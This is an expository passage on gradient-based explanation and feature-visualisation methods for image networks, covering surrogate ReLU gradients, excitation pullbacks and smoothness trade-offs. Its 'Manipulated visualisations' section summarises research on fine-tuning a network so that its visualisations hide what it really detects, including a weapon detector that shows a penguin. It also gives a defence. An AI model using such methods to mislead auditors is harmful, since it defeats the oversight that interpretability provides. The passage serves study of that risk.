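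Redirected ReLU and ProxyGrad do more than rescale the gradient, because rescaling a zero gradient cannot change the image. Redirected ReLU later switches to the true gradient, so its remaining steps optimize the real activation. ProxyGrad uses its surrogate gradient until the end, so it can keep moving away from an image even when no small change would improve it.

The generated images can reflect the backward rule as much as the target class. When Linse and colleagues raised the backward slope to 0.3, far above the best range, ProxyGrad produced something like animal faces for the class "poncho". They suspect that a large part of the network processes faces and dominates the surrogate signal. The forward pass provides a partial check, since the measured activations also fell when the slope became too high.

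Even with the true gradient, a single image that strongly activates a unit can mislead. Olah and colleagues generated an image for one unit that suggested it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur, which suggested that the unit detected this texture. The photographs that most strongly activated the unit supported this interpretation, and one of them showed a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so a picture of a cat would have shown only part of what activated it.

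An image that strongly activates a unit also may not resemble anything that activates it in practice. Without constraints, the search produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the network, much like adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues trace some of these patterns to pooling layers and to convolutions with large steps, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They get clearer images by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image during the search.

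Such constraints can lower the activation. In the ResNet-18 experiment with the true gradient, the activation after 500 steps was about 300 without blur and rotation and about 100 with them. The least constrained image therefore has the highest activation, and we cannot tell from the forward pass which image better represents what the unit detects in photographs. A constraint learned from real photographs gives the most realistic images, but it may be unclear which of their features come from the constraint and which from the network.

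### Manipulated visualisations

Someone who controls the model can exploit this gap between generated images and photographs. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a network so that the visualisation of a chosen unit shows an image of the attacker's choice, while the unit responds to photographs almost as before.

The attack relies on knowing roughly where the search begins, which is easy because standard software starts from noise with an average of zero. Between this starting region and the target image t, the attacker trains the unit's activation to follow

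f(q) = C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²,

where q is the current image, C is a constant and γ sets the steepness. The gradient of this function is γ(t − q), which points straight at the target. With γ = 10 and a step size of 0.05, each step covers half of the remaining distance. A second term in the training objective keeps the network's activations on ordinary images close to their original values.

Bareeva and colleagues manipulated ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" output resembled a Dalmatian. The network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among 16 networks of different sizes, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

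Their most worrying example is a weapon detector that someone has trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. The detector contains a feature for assault rifles, and an accurate visualisation of it would help an auditor discover the problem. After the attack, the visualisation shows a penguin, but the feature still detects rifles just as well as before.

The attack doesn't depend on a surrogate rule, because it changes the function that the forward pass computes. Bareeva and colleagues generated their images with true gradients. The attack also worked on vision transformers and on a small network with a smooth activation function, neither of which needs a special rule for inactive ReLUs. Their proof covers only plain gradient steps without constraints on the image, but the attack succeeded with random rotations and a more elaborate optimiser too.

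They did not test whether a surrogate rule would avoid the attack. Redirected ReLU would probably make little difference, because it acts only where the true gradient has vanished, and the attack ensures that there is one to follow. ProxyGrad might lead the optimization off the path the attacker prepared, but an attacker who knew it would be used could prepare another.

Checking the activation would not expose the attack either, because the modified unit does respond to the penguin image. It would be wrong to infer from this that the unit also detects penguins in photographs. Bareeva and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the real images that activate the unit most. For the rifle feature, the top 100 contained no penguins. For the wolf spider output, the top image was a Dalmatian, but the other leading images still indicated that it detects spiders.

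Geirhos and colleagues had earlier made visualisations misleading by adding parts to a network, such as a classifier that sends photographs and generated images along different routes. An auditor can spot such additions by inspecting the architecture, but fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

### Softening the gates

Excitation pullbacks are another surrogate gradient for ReLU networks. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, Satkiewicz (2025) argues that they reveal structure that is hard to see in the true gradient. The rule replaces each ReLU's mask of 0 or 1 with sigmoid(z/0.3), where z is the unit's pre-activation in the ordinary forward pass. This value is close to 1 for strongly active units, close to 0 for strongly inactive ones, and ½ at z = 0.

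The motivation is that a barely active unit counts as much in the true gradient as a strongly active one. Suppose a unit has z = 0.01, an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 5. It adds 0.05 to the output but 50 to the gradient. If z falls to −0.01, the output hardly changes, but the unit's contribution to the gradient drops from 50 to 0. With the soft gate, that contribution changes only from 25.4 to 24.6.

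The table compares the rules at a single unit. A positive signal now means that raising the unit's input would raise the target.

| Rule | z = −2, signal 1 | z = −2, signal −1 | z = 2, signal −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Redirected ReLU, when the layer's true signal is zero | 1 | 0 | – |
| ProxyGrad, slope 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Excitation pullback | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.999 |
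| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pullback keeps negative signals and negative weights, so it avoids the two known causes of maps that ignore the class. It is also closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages the true gradient over images with Gaussian noise. In a network with one hidden layer, this averaging replaces each mask with the probability that the unit is active, which is a similar S-shaped function of z. The pullback gets a comparable effect from a single backward pass, although the match is no longer exact in deeper networks.

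Satkiewicz computed pullbacks for ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, all trained on ImageNet. For one photograph from each of five classes, the pullbacks looked much more coherent than the true gradients. Satkiewicz then changed each photograph in ten steps towards each of the five classes and a sixth, "ostrich". Steps along the pullback added recognisable features of the target class, while steps along the true gradient added features that were hard to make out. Changing the constant from 0.3 to other values between about 0.15 and 0.5 gave similar pictures.

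To explain these pictures, Satkiewicz proposes the path stability hypothesis. A path consists of one unit from each layer, and it is active for an input if all its units are active. According to the hypothesis, each input acquires a core set of paths early in training, with these properties:

- A network that used only the core paths would give outputs that correlate strongly with those of the full network on the training data.
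- The paths that are active at any later point in training largely match the core set.
- In the trained network, multiplying the soft gates along a path gives a number roughly proportional to 1 for core paths and 0 for the others.

If all this is true, the pullback points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the core network, which largely determines the full network's decision.

This would be a good reason to trust the pullback, but it is still a conjecture, which Satkiewicz calls exploratory and expects to hold only partially. The hypothesis is also hard to satisfy because small changes in each layer multiply along a path. If 95% of the active units in every layer stay the same between two points in training, a network with 16 layers keeps only 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of its active paths.

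The evidence consists of pictures, and we know from guided backpropagation that a clear picture can be a poor guide to a network's decision. The ten-step experiment could provide better evidence if it compared how much each method raised the target logit, because the forward pass computes that logit. Satkiewicz also acknowledges that replacing the hard gates with soft ones when computing the output may change the predicted class, in which case the pullbacks would describe a model whose prediction differs from that of the model we want to explain. The method gave clear pictures less easily for a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, so the effect depends on how the network was trained.

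### Smoothness and faithfulness

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that speckle in gradients reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, which the sharp bend in the ReLU encourages. On this view, a method that removes the speckle explains a smoother surrogate function instead of the network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate function's gradient, summed over the data. The true gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For most other methods, nobody can write down the surrogate function, and for guided backpropagation a continuous one may not even exist. So the researchers instead measure how much each map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps, differs from that of the true gradient.

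The table gives their results, in arbitrary units, for two convolutional networks trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One uses ReLUs and the other uses a smoother activation function.

| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: difference | Smooth: frequency | Smooth: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
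| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |

In the ReLU network, the methods that smoothed the maps also moved furthest from the true gradient on this measure. But surrogate rules don't always smooth a map. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation produced a grainier map than the true gradient did (0.294 versus 0.263).

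The difference in frequency is a weak measure of faithfulness. The true gradient with every sign reversed would get a perfect score of zero, and a map for the wrong class could also score well. Even the full explanation gap is a good measure only if a good explanation is one that describes the effect of tiny changes, but some surrogates predict the effects of larger interventions better than the true gradient does.

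Mehrpanah and colleagues instead propose training a smoother network. Their activation function is the softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its derivative is sigmoid(βz), so with β = 1/0.3 it would give the same gate as the excitation pullback. But they use the softplus in the forward pass too, so the smooth map is the true gradient of the network that makes the predictions. Using the softplus nearly halved the frequency of the true gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202. The smoother networks typically took longer to train, and the method cannot explain a ReLU network that already exists.

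Satkiewicz agrees with Mehrpanah and colleagues that the ReLU's abrupt switching causes much of the speckle, but they disagree about whether an explanation should include the speckle. The answer may depend on how large a change to the image we want to predict the effect of. The true gradient, speckle included, is exact until the change switches a unit on or off, but a pullback with soft gates might better predict the effect of a larger change. Moving an image by steps of different sizes and measuring the logit each time would show whether the pullback ever becomes more accurate than the true gradient, and at what step size.
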